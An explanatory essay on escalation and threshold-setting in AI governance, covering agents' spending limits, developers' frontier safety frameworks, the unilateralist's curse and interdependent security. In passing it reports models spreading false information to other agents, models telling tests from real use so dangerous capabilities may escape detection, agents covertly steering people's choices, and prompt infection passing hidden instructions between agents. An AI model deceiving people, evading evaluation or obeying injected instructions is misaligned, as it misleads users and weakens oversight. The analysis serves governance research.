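# Escalation across organisations in AI governance: local thresholds, common standards and coordination without a central authority

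## What escalation is and what coordinating it without a central authority involves

Escalation means passing a decision or a warning to a person or body with more authority to act on it. A bank teller who calls the branch manager before paying out an unusually large sum is escalating, and so is a junior doctor who wakes the consultant. Companies and governments now need a similar arrangement for AI, because some systems place orders, change records and contact other companies' systems on their own, and some of those actions call for human judgement.

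Such a system is usually called an agent, meaning an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, in a loop, towards a goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the loop as repeatedly planning, acting and observing the outcome. Its definition excludes a language model that answers one prompt and stops. National cyber security agencies use a looser description. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) covers systems that rely on an AI model to interpret the world, make decisions and act. The US agency CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May as joint guidance from agencies in five countries.

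An agent has a developer, which trains the AI model, and a deployer, which puts the AI system to use and gives the agent its tools, permissions and budget. The same company can be both.

Each of them sets thresholds, which are the levels of risk, capability, cost or doubt at which an organisation requires escalation or added safeguards. A deployer's threshold is often a sum of money, while developers also set thresholds for what a model can do. Sovereignty here means an organisation's or state's final say over its own thresholds, approvals and systems. A hospital that decides for itself which purchases need a signature is sovereign in this sense, and no supplier can overrule it.

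### One escalation inside a single organisation

Suppose a company's agent pays invoices, and one arrives for $12,000 from a firm that has never charged more than $2,000. The software around the agent detects this event, the proposed payment, before any money moves and compares it with a threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives a rule simple enough to program: escalate if the estimated chance of success falls below a set level, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. Any one of these conditions is enough, so a cheap action still goes to a person if nobody can undo it.

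The threshold in that rule can be calculated. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) compares the labour cost of asking a human, *c*ₗ, with the higher cost of a wrong action, *c*ᵥᵥ. If the agent's chance of being right is *p*, acting costs (1 − *p*) × *c*ᵥᵥ on average and asking always costs *c*ₗ, so asking is cheaper whenever *p* < 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*ᵥᵥ. If asking takes $50 of a manager's time and a mistake would cost $1,000, the agent should ask unless it is at least 95% likely to be right. If the mistake would cost only $200, the threshold drops to 75%. The calculation is correct only if the agent's estimate of its own reliability is accurate. Two organisations can run the same agent and reason in the same way but still arrive at different thresholds, because a mistake costs them different amounts.

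Once the event exceeds the threshold, it has to be escalated to somebody. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a design for workspaces that people and agents share, the agent declares that it abstains and gives a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence or a limit to its authority. A component called the Coordinator records this and opens an escalation to the right person or group. Everyone in the workspace answers to this single Coordinator.

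Meanwhile the agent holds the action. This can delay other agents, since one person may supervise many of them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) starts from two paused coding agents waiting for the same human, where a question that an agent could have settled itself delays one that it could not. An organisation therefore needs a timeout rule for what happens to a pending action if nobody with authority answers in time. CHAP lets an agent attach a default answer to a minor question, and the agent proceeds on that default when the time runs out. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, sets a stricter rule for actions in general, under which no action goes ahead until every control that applies has confirmed it.

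Then a person decides. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, wants human approval at checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly recommends it for high-impact or sensitive ones. But approval is weaker evidence of judgement than it looks. Requests can be too frequent or too technical, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes, or can arrive after the real decision has been made. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a trial in which people's AI agents were covertly assigned to favour one option, and people picked that option 86% of the time.

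The decision takes effect when the agent resumes, stops or does something in between. Tallam, who works for an AI vendor, lists six ways to interrupt an agent: pause it, escalate, narrow its permissions, modify the action, defer the action until some condition holds, or roll back what the agent has done. All six require the company to control both the agent and the records it changes.

### A purchase that crosses a boundary

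This fictitious example comes up again in later sections. A buyer runs a purchasing agent, a supplier runs a sales agent, and both companies rent the underlying model from the same developer. At 9 a.m. the two agents agree on terms for $30,000 of servers.

| | Buyer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may commit alone up to | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| This order goes to | The procurement manager | Nobody |
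| Timeout rule | No answer within 24 hours: drop the order | No cancellation within 4 hours: ship the goods |

The buyer's agent does what its owner intended. The order exceeds the agent's limit, so it holds the payment and asks the procurement manager to approve it. The same sum is well under the supplier's limit, so nobody there is told, and the servers leave the warehouse at 1 p.m. The procurement manager reads the request at 3 p.m. and refuses it.

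Up to this point the buyer's procedure has worked. It detected the event, compared it with the right threshold and sent it to the right person, who decided within the time allowed. The hold failed because it froze only the buyer's agent, and the buyer does not control the supplier's warehouse. A stricter limit at the buyer would not have helped, since the order had already exceeded the existing one. The supplier followed all of its own rules.

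The developer cannot fix this either. It can withdraw the model from one company or both, but it does not know either spending limit, and switching off the sales agent does not bring back a lorry that has already left. Sharing a model may even make the problem worse. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, so the supplier's agent is a poor check on an error by the buyer's agent.

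Their report describes a similar case, also hypothetical. A buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000, realises that it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit partway through a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and closes the deal above the corrected limit. Here the fault lies inside the buyer's own systems, in the comparison with the threshold. If the transaction had stayed within one company, someone could have reversed it. Because a second company is involved, the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest having the agent seek confirmation just before it commits, which the buyer can arrange alone, and adding a cooling-off period, which only the marketplace can provide.

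In mid-2026, deals negotiated by AI agents on both sides were still slightly ahead of practice. Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate with its suppliers, but the suppliers use human negotiators.

### Three tiers of governance

How much lost control a company can regain depends on what binds it to the other party. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

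Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. It sets all the permissions, can combine all the logs, and can build its systems so that shutting down one agent also shuts down the helpers that agent started. The organisation keeps formal control but may lose practical control, because agents can act faster than people can review and tired reviewers start approving by reflex.

Federated governance means that several organisations act under agreed common rules while none governs the whole. The report compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though two national regulators and two air traffic control systems handle it, because the International Civil Aviation Organization supplies a common framework. Two divisions of one business can also be federated if each has its own authority and interests. Each member gives up some control. It cannot inspect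 the other side's agents, its logs stop at the boundary, and it cannot on its own take back a commitment the other side has accepted or data the other side has received. The common rules can restore some of this control through a joint log, agreed meanings for words such as "authorise", or a waiting period before transactions become final. Each of these needs the consent of the other members or of whoever runs the shared platform.

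In an open environment, an agent meets counterparties with whom its organisation shares no agreed rules. Nobody has the authority to issue identities that every agent must carry, or to order all agents to shut down. The deployer may not know whose agent it is dealing with, or whether the other party is an agent at all. It can still confine its own agent to a narrow set of harmless actions, or adopt voluntary standards and look for counterparties that have done the same. In either case, Reid and colleagues advise it to treat unknown counterparties as untrusted.

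A company can change tier without deciding to. For example, a customer-service agent built to talk to people comes under someone else's influence as soon as a customer sends their own agent to talk to it. The Gradient Institute drew on published research and conversations with a selection of firms to develop the scheme, which sorts cases but doesn't include figures for how often control fails at each tier.

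### What "no central authority" can mean

The phrase covers three situations that are easy to run together, and the tiers do not separate them completely.

The two companies may have no common rules. If the buyer's agent finds the supplier's agent on the open web, the companies may never have agreed when an order becomes binding or what one must do when the other asks it to wait. Even a supplier that wanted to respect the buyer's hold would then have no agreed way to recognise one.

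Organisations may share rules that no one enforces. Both companies have adopted a published standard that requires a supplier to wait for the buyer's approval before shipping. If the supplier ships early, the buyer can complain or change suppliers, but no body can penalise the breach. Voluntary identity standards for agents are in this position today. The technical specifications are mature, according to Reid and colleagues, but no participant can compel the rest to use them, and many agents have no verifiable identity.

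Or there may be an enforcer with limited powers. The deal takes place on a marketplace that can impose a waiting period, suspend the supplier's agent and rule on disputes. It cannot set the buyer's $10,000 limit, and it has no power outside its own platform. The AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace, is a small real example. Its operator eventually banned OpenAI's o3 model, which had spread false information to the other agents for months. The ban worked, but it came after the damage was done and applied only within the Village.

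Federated governance can take either of the last two forms, depending on whether the members enforce their agreement themselves or a platform enforces it for them. An open environment may have no common rules, or a voluntary standard that some of the agents follow. Because these arrangements differ in enforcement, a marketplace that keeps its sellers in order by threatening to suspend them provides little evidence about a standard that nobody can enforce.

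The law still applies to the parties in all three situations. The buyer may well have a claim against the supplier, and a court may uphold it. But courts and dispute procedures take weeks or years, and in the example the supplier's timeout rule left four hours. The companies lack an authority that can bind them both before the servers ship.

When each organisation keeps the final say over its own thresholds, can a warning or decision still reach someone entitled to act on it? Can one organisation's hold stop the others in time if nobody can order them to stop? The evidence has to answer both questions, including for an organisation that would gain by carrying on.

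## How each organisation sets its own threshold

In the server purchase, the buyer's $10,000 limit and the supplier's $50,000 limit are thresholds on actions an agent is about to take. The developer whose model runs both agents also has thresholds on the model itself, based on what it could do for anyone who used it. A model that crosses one of these thresholds needs extra safeguards before any customer gives it a task.

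### Thresholds on a model

Developers publish these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage severe risks as their models improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most of this work remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies promised to state the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated, and each then chose that point itself.

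METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted the elements in twelve such policies in 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's finding that nine of the twelve have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Nine specify how often to evaluate a model, and all twelve include some mechanism for accountability. The count doesn't measure how strict each element is, and METR cautioned that each policy takes a distinct approach.

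Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its thresholds on the main ways in which a model could cause severe harm. The company defines the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause such harm, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. Because a model can improve between assessments, the company also sets a lower alert threshold to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company analyses it more closely and prepares a response plan.

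These thresholds depend on tests, which are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Some developers have responded by changing what they need to prove. Since October 2024, Anthropic has asked for a positive argument that a model is safe enough, instead of relying on tests specified in advance. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A developer therefore has to decide which level of capability matters and how much doubt to accept about whether a model has reached it.

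### Three developers on cyber risk

The differences are easiest to see on cyber attacks, where Anterola and colleagues compare the wording of three leading developers. A "zero-day" in the table is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework version | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 | 2, April 2025 |
| Cyber threshold | None | One critical level, as worded in September 2025 | Two levels, High and Critical |
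| What crosses it | No trigger | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | High: automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws. Critical: building zero-day attacks on many hardened critical systems without human help, or planning and executing new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Basis | No trigger | Expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI | Capability |

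If a model breaks into a reasonably hardened company network from start to finish in a test, it reaches the High level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind must also assess how much harm the model would add. If the likely attackers could already get in with tools they can buy, the model may add little harm and stay below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the same capability can meet OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. The result would trigger nothing under Anthropic's policy, although the company still tests for cyber capability.

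A capability trigger is easier to check than an expected-harm trigger, since a developer can build a practice network and watch what the model does. But a model's success there is weak evidence of how much crime it would cause. An expected-harm trigger is based directly on the harm expected, but it requires figures that nobody has with any precision. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the extra harm from one model is even harder to estimate.

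Anthropic meant to set a threshold for cyber capabilities. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, it described the capability that concerned it but said the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. It dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026, without settling either. The four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, cover two levels of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

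The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is more hopeful. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published in the same month that Anthropic dropped its category, claims an emerging consensus on core cyber thresholds, but also calls them "inherently difficult" to set because new vulnerabilities keep appearing and old ones get patched. The consensus is at best partial. Anterola and colleagues find that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, but neither of the other two developers has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level.

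OpenAI had to apply that level in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It put Astra under its strictest security rules and began monitoring all use of the model with tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Many research workloads stayed paused until they met the new standard. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, so its row in the table may soon be out of date.

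The frameworks also differ in when a threshold takes effect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Google DeepMind requires a check that safeguards against misuse are sufficient, but only for external deployment. A model used only by employees might therefore need clearance at OpenAI but not at Google DeepMind.

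In either case the company escalates the matter internally. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and a separate body of trustees. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board provides oversight. Neither process includes anyone from a rival developer or a company that uses the model.

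### Thresholds on an action

Deployers such as hospitals and retailers can list what they don't want an agent to do unsupervised, even though they can't measure whether a model could build a cyber weapon. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) gives sample rules for payments, file access, email recipients and destructive commands. A hard rule blocks the action or sends it to a person. A soft rule produces a warning that the system weighs with other information before deciding.

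A policy for the buyer's purchasing agent might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Ground | The agent is about to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Commit more than $10,000 | The procurement manager must approve |
| Reversibility | Place an order that the buyer cannot cancel for a full refund | The procurement manager must approve, whatever the amount |
| Confidence | Act with an estimated chance of being right below 95% | A purchasing clerk checks first |
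| Data sensitivity | Send bank details to a recipient outside the approved list | The finance office must approve |
| Data sensitivity | Open a file that holds passwords or access keys | The software blocks it |

As in the handbook's rule, any one ground is enough to hold the action. Software can apply the amount rule by comparing two numbers. The reversibility rule is harder to apply because somebody has to read the supplier's terms. Cheng and colleagues would let a language model assess such cases, which saves human time but makes the safeguard depend on another model's judgement.

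Even a seemingly simple rule leaves a choice between blocking an action and asking a human to approve it. In the sample table by Cheng and colleagues, the system blocks an agent that tries to read a credential file, while their sample code sends the same category of action to a human for approval. Either may be reasonable, but only requiring approval creates an escalation, which somebody has to be available to answer.

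Suppose a wrong payment loses the whole sum, and a review costs $50 and always catches the error. By the cost comparison described earlier, asking is cheaper once the payment exceeds $50 divided by the agent's error rate. An error rate of 1 in 200 gives a limit of $10,000, while 1 in 1,000 gives $50,000. So the buyer and the supplier could be using the same rule and differ only in how often they think their agents make mistakes.

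Neither company is likely to know its error rate that well. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 consecutive payments without a mistake. A new agent has no such record, and a change of model makes the old record a poor guide.

Published advice offers little help in setting a threshold. The payment rule from Cheng and colleagues escalates transactions above "policy thresholds" but gives no amount, and they state that nobody has yet validated their framework in production or in a comparative study. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, leaves the thresholds for human escalation, by risk level and amount, to be calibrated later, and says that no value in his book comes from measurement. A company that copies a junior buyer's spending limit at least has some past experience to go on, though only of mistakes made by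 humans.

Developers also set action thresholds for their own systems. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August 2026, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Like the buyer's rule and unlike the supplier's, this one defaults to stopping when time runs out. OpenAI does not explain why it chose 30 minutes. It estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

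### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Under their frameworks, all three developers consider what their competitors do when deciding how much protection is enough, whereas a purchasing limit can stay the same whatever a competitor does.

OpenAI sets its threshold using "marginal risk", as Anterola and colleagues point out. This is the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk other models already pose. If a comparable model is freely available without safeguards, a developer can argue that releasing its own adds little risk.

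Google DeepMind judges its own risk and security partly by comparison with other developers. Its framework describes some safeguards as effective for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When the company decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are equally capable and have few safeguards, it treats the risk added by its own release as probably low. It may also judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models.

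Anthropic made the largest change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 replaced that commitment with promises that depend on competitors. In the version from July, Anthropic undertakes to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, in two situations:

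- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their protection.

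Neither promise applies when a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is when competitive pressure would be strongest. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises do not cover, but it does not commit to doing so.

Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened when it changed the policy. Google DeepMind similarly reasons that a safeguard protects few people if attackers can avoid it by switching to another company's model.

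Anterola and colleagues object to developers setting their thresholds separately. When outsiders can't compare or audit the thresholds, a company can release a model under weak conditions and still claim to be as careful as its competitors, who then face pressure to match it. Clauses that let developers take rivals' releases into account could make that pressure an accepted reason for weaker safeguards. If one developer relaxes a safeguard because a competitor's model is already available without it, the competitor can cite that release to justify relaxing another safeguard on its next model. Protection would then have fallen twice, even though both developers had followed their own policies.

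A developer also has to judge how capable its rivals' unreleased models are and how well they are protected, with limited knowledge of them and a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. Similarly, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, OpenAI said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, although this put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI now wants laboratories to share common standards.

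Anthropic has some safeguards against abuse of the marginal risk argument. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trustees must approve the risk report, and the company must explain how the comparison with competitors affected its assessment. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. Relying heavily on the argument is therefore itself a threshold for escalation, although the people who apply that threshold still belong to Anthropic or its trust.

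OpenAI's pause counts against the bleakest reading of these clauses. OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, which it described as independent of any security incident. So developers do sometimes stop without a guarantee that their rivals will. But because these delays lasted weeks or months, and OpenAI's followed security failures in its own systems, they are weak evidence that a company would accept a long delay over a danger that hasn't yet appeared.

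### The case for keeping thresholds local

Despite these weaknesses, organisations have good reasons to set their own thresholds, the most practical being that they know things outsiders don't. The buyer knows which suppliers give refunds and how busy its procurement manager is. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which an outsider would struggle to judge. After its security incident in July 2026, OpenAI examined research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely restart. A common rule could have required OpenAI to be careful, but it could hardly have specified which of the company's systems were safe.

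Responsibility is another reason for each organisation to set its own threshold. The buyer pays for the servers, so it has reason to take its own limit seriously. Anterola and colleagues describe California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as placing the duty to mitigate catastrophic risks on the developer, and a company that must answer for a decision can fairly ask to make it. However, both laws define catastrophic risk in the same way for every developer they cover: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Legal responsibility therefore supports a company's freedom to be stricter, but is also compatible with a shared minimum.

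Organisations have reason to keep thresholds confidential, because publishing one can help people evade it. A dishonest supplier that knew the buyer's limit could stay under it by splitting a $30,000 order into four invoices of $7,500. Anthropic lists four main reasons for withholding parts of its risk reports: legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy. Since July, Anthropic's policy has required the company to share the full version with at least 200 employees. Previously, the full version went to all regular staff. But an organisation can keep a threshold from the public and still show it to a checker. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who see almost everything and publish their criticism, although it requires a full review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.

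Separate thresholds also let organisations try different rules. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. It found that testing every three months led teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones, so it changed the interval to six months. It has repeatedly revised its threshold for automated research and admits that the idea has been difficult to put into practice. Developers also reach opposite conclusions about the same danger. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its main security standard must withstand, reasoning that few employees could steal a model. A year later Google DeepMind raised its standard for misuse risks to include measures against insiders, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

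A single industry rule would have hidden that disagreement. But others can learn from it only if the companies publish what happened in a comparable form, and Anterola and colleagues find that companies often rely on internal tests that outsiders can't check. A company may also change its policy as much for convenience as because of anything it has learned.

The strongest argument for separate thresholds is that they keep one mistake from affecting every organisation. If every developer had adopted Anthropic's list of thresholds in early 2026, none would have had a cyber trigger when Astra's test results arrived that August. OpenAI had one because it had chosen different thresholds. Likewise, if one deployer sets its payment limit too high, only that company loses money, but if a whole industry shares the limit, every company in it could.

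How far this protection extends depends on whom a mistake harms. A buyer that sets a careless payment limit mostly hurts itself, and other organisations can learn from its loss. When a model can attack computer networks, the victims may have no connection to its developer, and attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. A second developer's stricter threshold does not help those victims if the first developer has already released its model.

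## What goes wrong when every organisation sets its own threshold

The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will wrongly judge a dangerous release to be safe.

### One permissive organisation is enough

Suppose ten organisations could each publish the weights of a model that can break into computer networks. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once they are public, anyone can copy and run it. Publication would do more harm than good, and all ten organisations want what is best for the public. Each independently judges whether publication is safe, with a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the other roughly 40% of cases, at least one organisation publishes the weights, which is enough to cause the harm.

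When each organisation decides for itself whether to proceed, the chance that at least one proceeds by mistake grows with the number of organisations. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If *N* organisations each have an independent probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is 5%, that chance is 40% with ten organisations, 64% with twenty and 92% with fifty. To reduce it to 5% with ten organisations, each would need an error rate of about 0.5%.

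The curse can arise even when no one is selfish or biased. In the paper's model, each organisation's estimate of an act's value is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. Each organisation acts if its estimate is positive, so whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single organisation wrongly proceeds about 16% of the time, but at least one of four does so about 50% of the time.

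Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. Austin expected little harm, but the rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The 40% figure assumes that the organisations err independently. If all ten rely on the same flawed test, they are either all right or all wrong, and the chance that any of them proceeds falls to 5%. If they share a test half the time and judge independently the other half, the chance is about 23%. Correlated judgement makes a mistaken release less likely but harder to catch, because organisations that share a flawed test will confirm each other's mistake, while one that errs alone can discover its error by asking the other nine. Reid and colleagues expect some of this overlap among AI agents, because companies tend to use the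 same few commercial models and agents drift towards any consensus they encounter, including among other companies' agents.

Giving every organisation a veto creates the opposite problem. If ten organisations must all approve a useful action and each independently wrongly refuses 5% of the time, they block it about 40% of the time.

An organisation can partly correct for the curse without contacting anyone. It should suppose that it is the only one in favour. Nine others would then have looked at the same question and declined, so its own estimate is probably too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this justifies when true values and errors both vary with a standard deviation of 1. If only one organisation could act, it should do so on any estimate above zero. If two could act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four could, at least 1. The correction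 works best if the others make it too, and each needs to know roughly how many others there are.

If organisations can communicate, they can share evidence, vote or defer to an existing institution. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975 produced guidelines for the research.

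Deferring to the group also has costs. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour it, since people who defied their contemporaries started much of what we now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably opposed a leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online post, treats this concession as a reason to reject deference. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too strongly, so that the curse partly corrected for this. Both replies are plausible, but neither shows that deference would have done better.

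Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but doubts that it matters everywhere. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch dangerous drugs. He thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three. On this view, an organisation should defer more when nobody downstream can correct its mistake, as when it publishes model weights, which can't be recalled the way a bank may be able to stop a mistaken payment. Ellsberg's case also suggests that an organisation can reasonably wait for others to agree before it takes a dangerous action, but an employee who waits for a majority before raising an alarm may never raise it.

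AI developers already meet the conditions for the unilateralist's curse, because they assess the same dangers separately and reach different conclusions. The curse is still a prediction, though. A clear case would be if several developers held back a capability as too dangerous, and another released it and caused the harm they feared.

### Precautions lose value when partners take none

An organisation may judge a danger correctly and still decide that protection isn't worth the money. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) explain why in *Interdependent Security*, using airline baggage as an example. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb can also arrive in a bag transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and passed through Frankfurt and London, where neither airport inspected the bag.

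AI agents can pass on dangers in a similar way. Reid and colleagues describe prompt infection, in which hidden instructions in a message make the agent reading it repeat them to other agents. A company that has secured its own systems may still receive such a message from a partner that hasn't.

Consider two companies whose agents exchange messages, with these figures for each:

- An unprotected company has a probability *p* = 0.2 of suffering a breach that starts in its own systems.
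- An unprotected company has a probability *q* = 0.5 of passing a breach to its partner.
- A breach costs its victim *L* = $1,000, and a second breach adds nothing to the loss.
- Protection costs *c* = $150. It prevents every breach that would start in the company's own systems but does not stop one arriving from its partner.

Each company's expected cost is then:

| | Its partner protects | Its partner does not |
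|---|---|---|
| The company protects | *c* = $150 | *c* + *qL* = $650 |
| The company does not | *pL* = $200 | *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* = $600 |

The factor (1 − *p*) appears because a breach from the partner adds a loss only if the company hasn't already suffered one of its own.

If the partner protects, the company's expected cost is $150 with protection and $200 without it, so protection pays whenever *c* is below *pL*. If the partner does not protect, the expected cost is $650 with protection and $600 without it. Protection then pays only if *c* + *qL* is less than *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*, which simplifies to *c* < *pL*(1 − *q*), or $100 here. The limit is halved because half the time the partner would pass on a breach anyway, and the company would have paid for protection without avoiding a loss.

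Protection costs $150, which is between the two limits, so there are two stable outcomes. If both companies protect, each pays $150 and neither wants to stop. If neither protects, each expects to lose $600, but a company that started protecting alone would raise its expected cost to $650.

They can escape this without an enforcer, because each company wants to protect itself once it is sure that the other will. If protection cost $210, each company would prefer to stay unprotected even if the other protected itself, although both would be better off paying $210 than losing $600. Assurance would then not be enough, and an agreement would need some penalty for breaking it.

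A company with unusually low costs can also start the process. If one of the two could protect itself for $90, it would do so whatever its partner did, and the partner would then gain by spending its $150. With more companies, Kunreuther and Heal expect a tipping point, where the rest follow once enough have protected themselves. Even at equal costs, a company could protect itself first, expecting its partner to follow, and end up with a cost of $150 instead of $600. But this works only if the partner can verify the protection, which is hard for companies that run AI agents because by default neither can inspect the other's systems.

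A company can also reduce the risk it receives from its partner. When Kunreuther and Heal were writing, El Al was the only airline that screened bags transferred from other airlines. In the example, if a filter on incoming messages brought *q* below 0.25, the $150 protection would be worthwhile whatever the partner did, although the filter would have its own cost. Reid and colleagues suggest a filter in which an isolated agent with no permission to take actions rewrites untrusted text before any other agent reads it.

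With more partners, the result depends on how breaches spread. If ten companies are all unprotected and each breach can reach only one other company, as a bag can go to only one connecting flight, protection is worth about $120 to any one of them. But if each of a company's nine partners independently had a 50% chance of infecting it, protection would be worth only about 39 cents. Kunreuther and Heal similarly find that on a computer network, where one infected machine can compromise the rest, the incentive to protect any one machine approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

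Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts to spread harmful instructions between agents in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. The count supports the model's assumption that an attack can arrive through someone else's agent. The model also predicts that companies will spend less on protection because their partners are careless, but this has not been tested among AI organisations.

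### When the weakest member decides the outcome

How much one careless organisation matters depends on how the organisations' efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes cases where the result depends on the smallest contribution, the sum of all contributions or the largest contribution.

The table uses invented figures for three equally capable models whose safeguards stop 90%, 80% and 30% of attempted misuse. It shows the protection the public gets if the strictest developer improves from 90% to 99%, or if the weakest improves from 30% to 80%. The middle row gives the average instead of the sum.

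| What decides the result | Example | At first | Strictest improves | Weakest improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest | Attackers choose whichever model they like | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| The sum | Attackers are spread evenly over the models | 67% | 70% | 83% |
| The best | One developer's detection protects everyone | 90% | 99% | 90% |

If attackers can freely choose which model to use, the strictest developer's extra work gives the public no added protection. In practice, the model with the weakest safeguards may also be less capable, so some attackers will accept stricter safeguards to use a better model, and the result will lie between the first two rows. For detection, however, one very good team may be enough, because a developer that discovers a new method of attack can warn the others.

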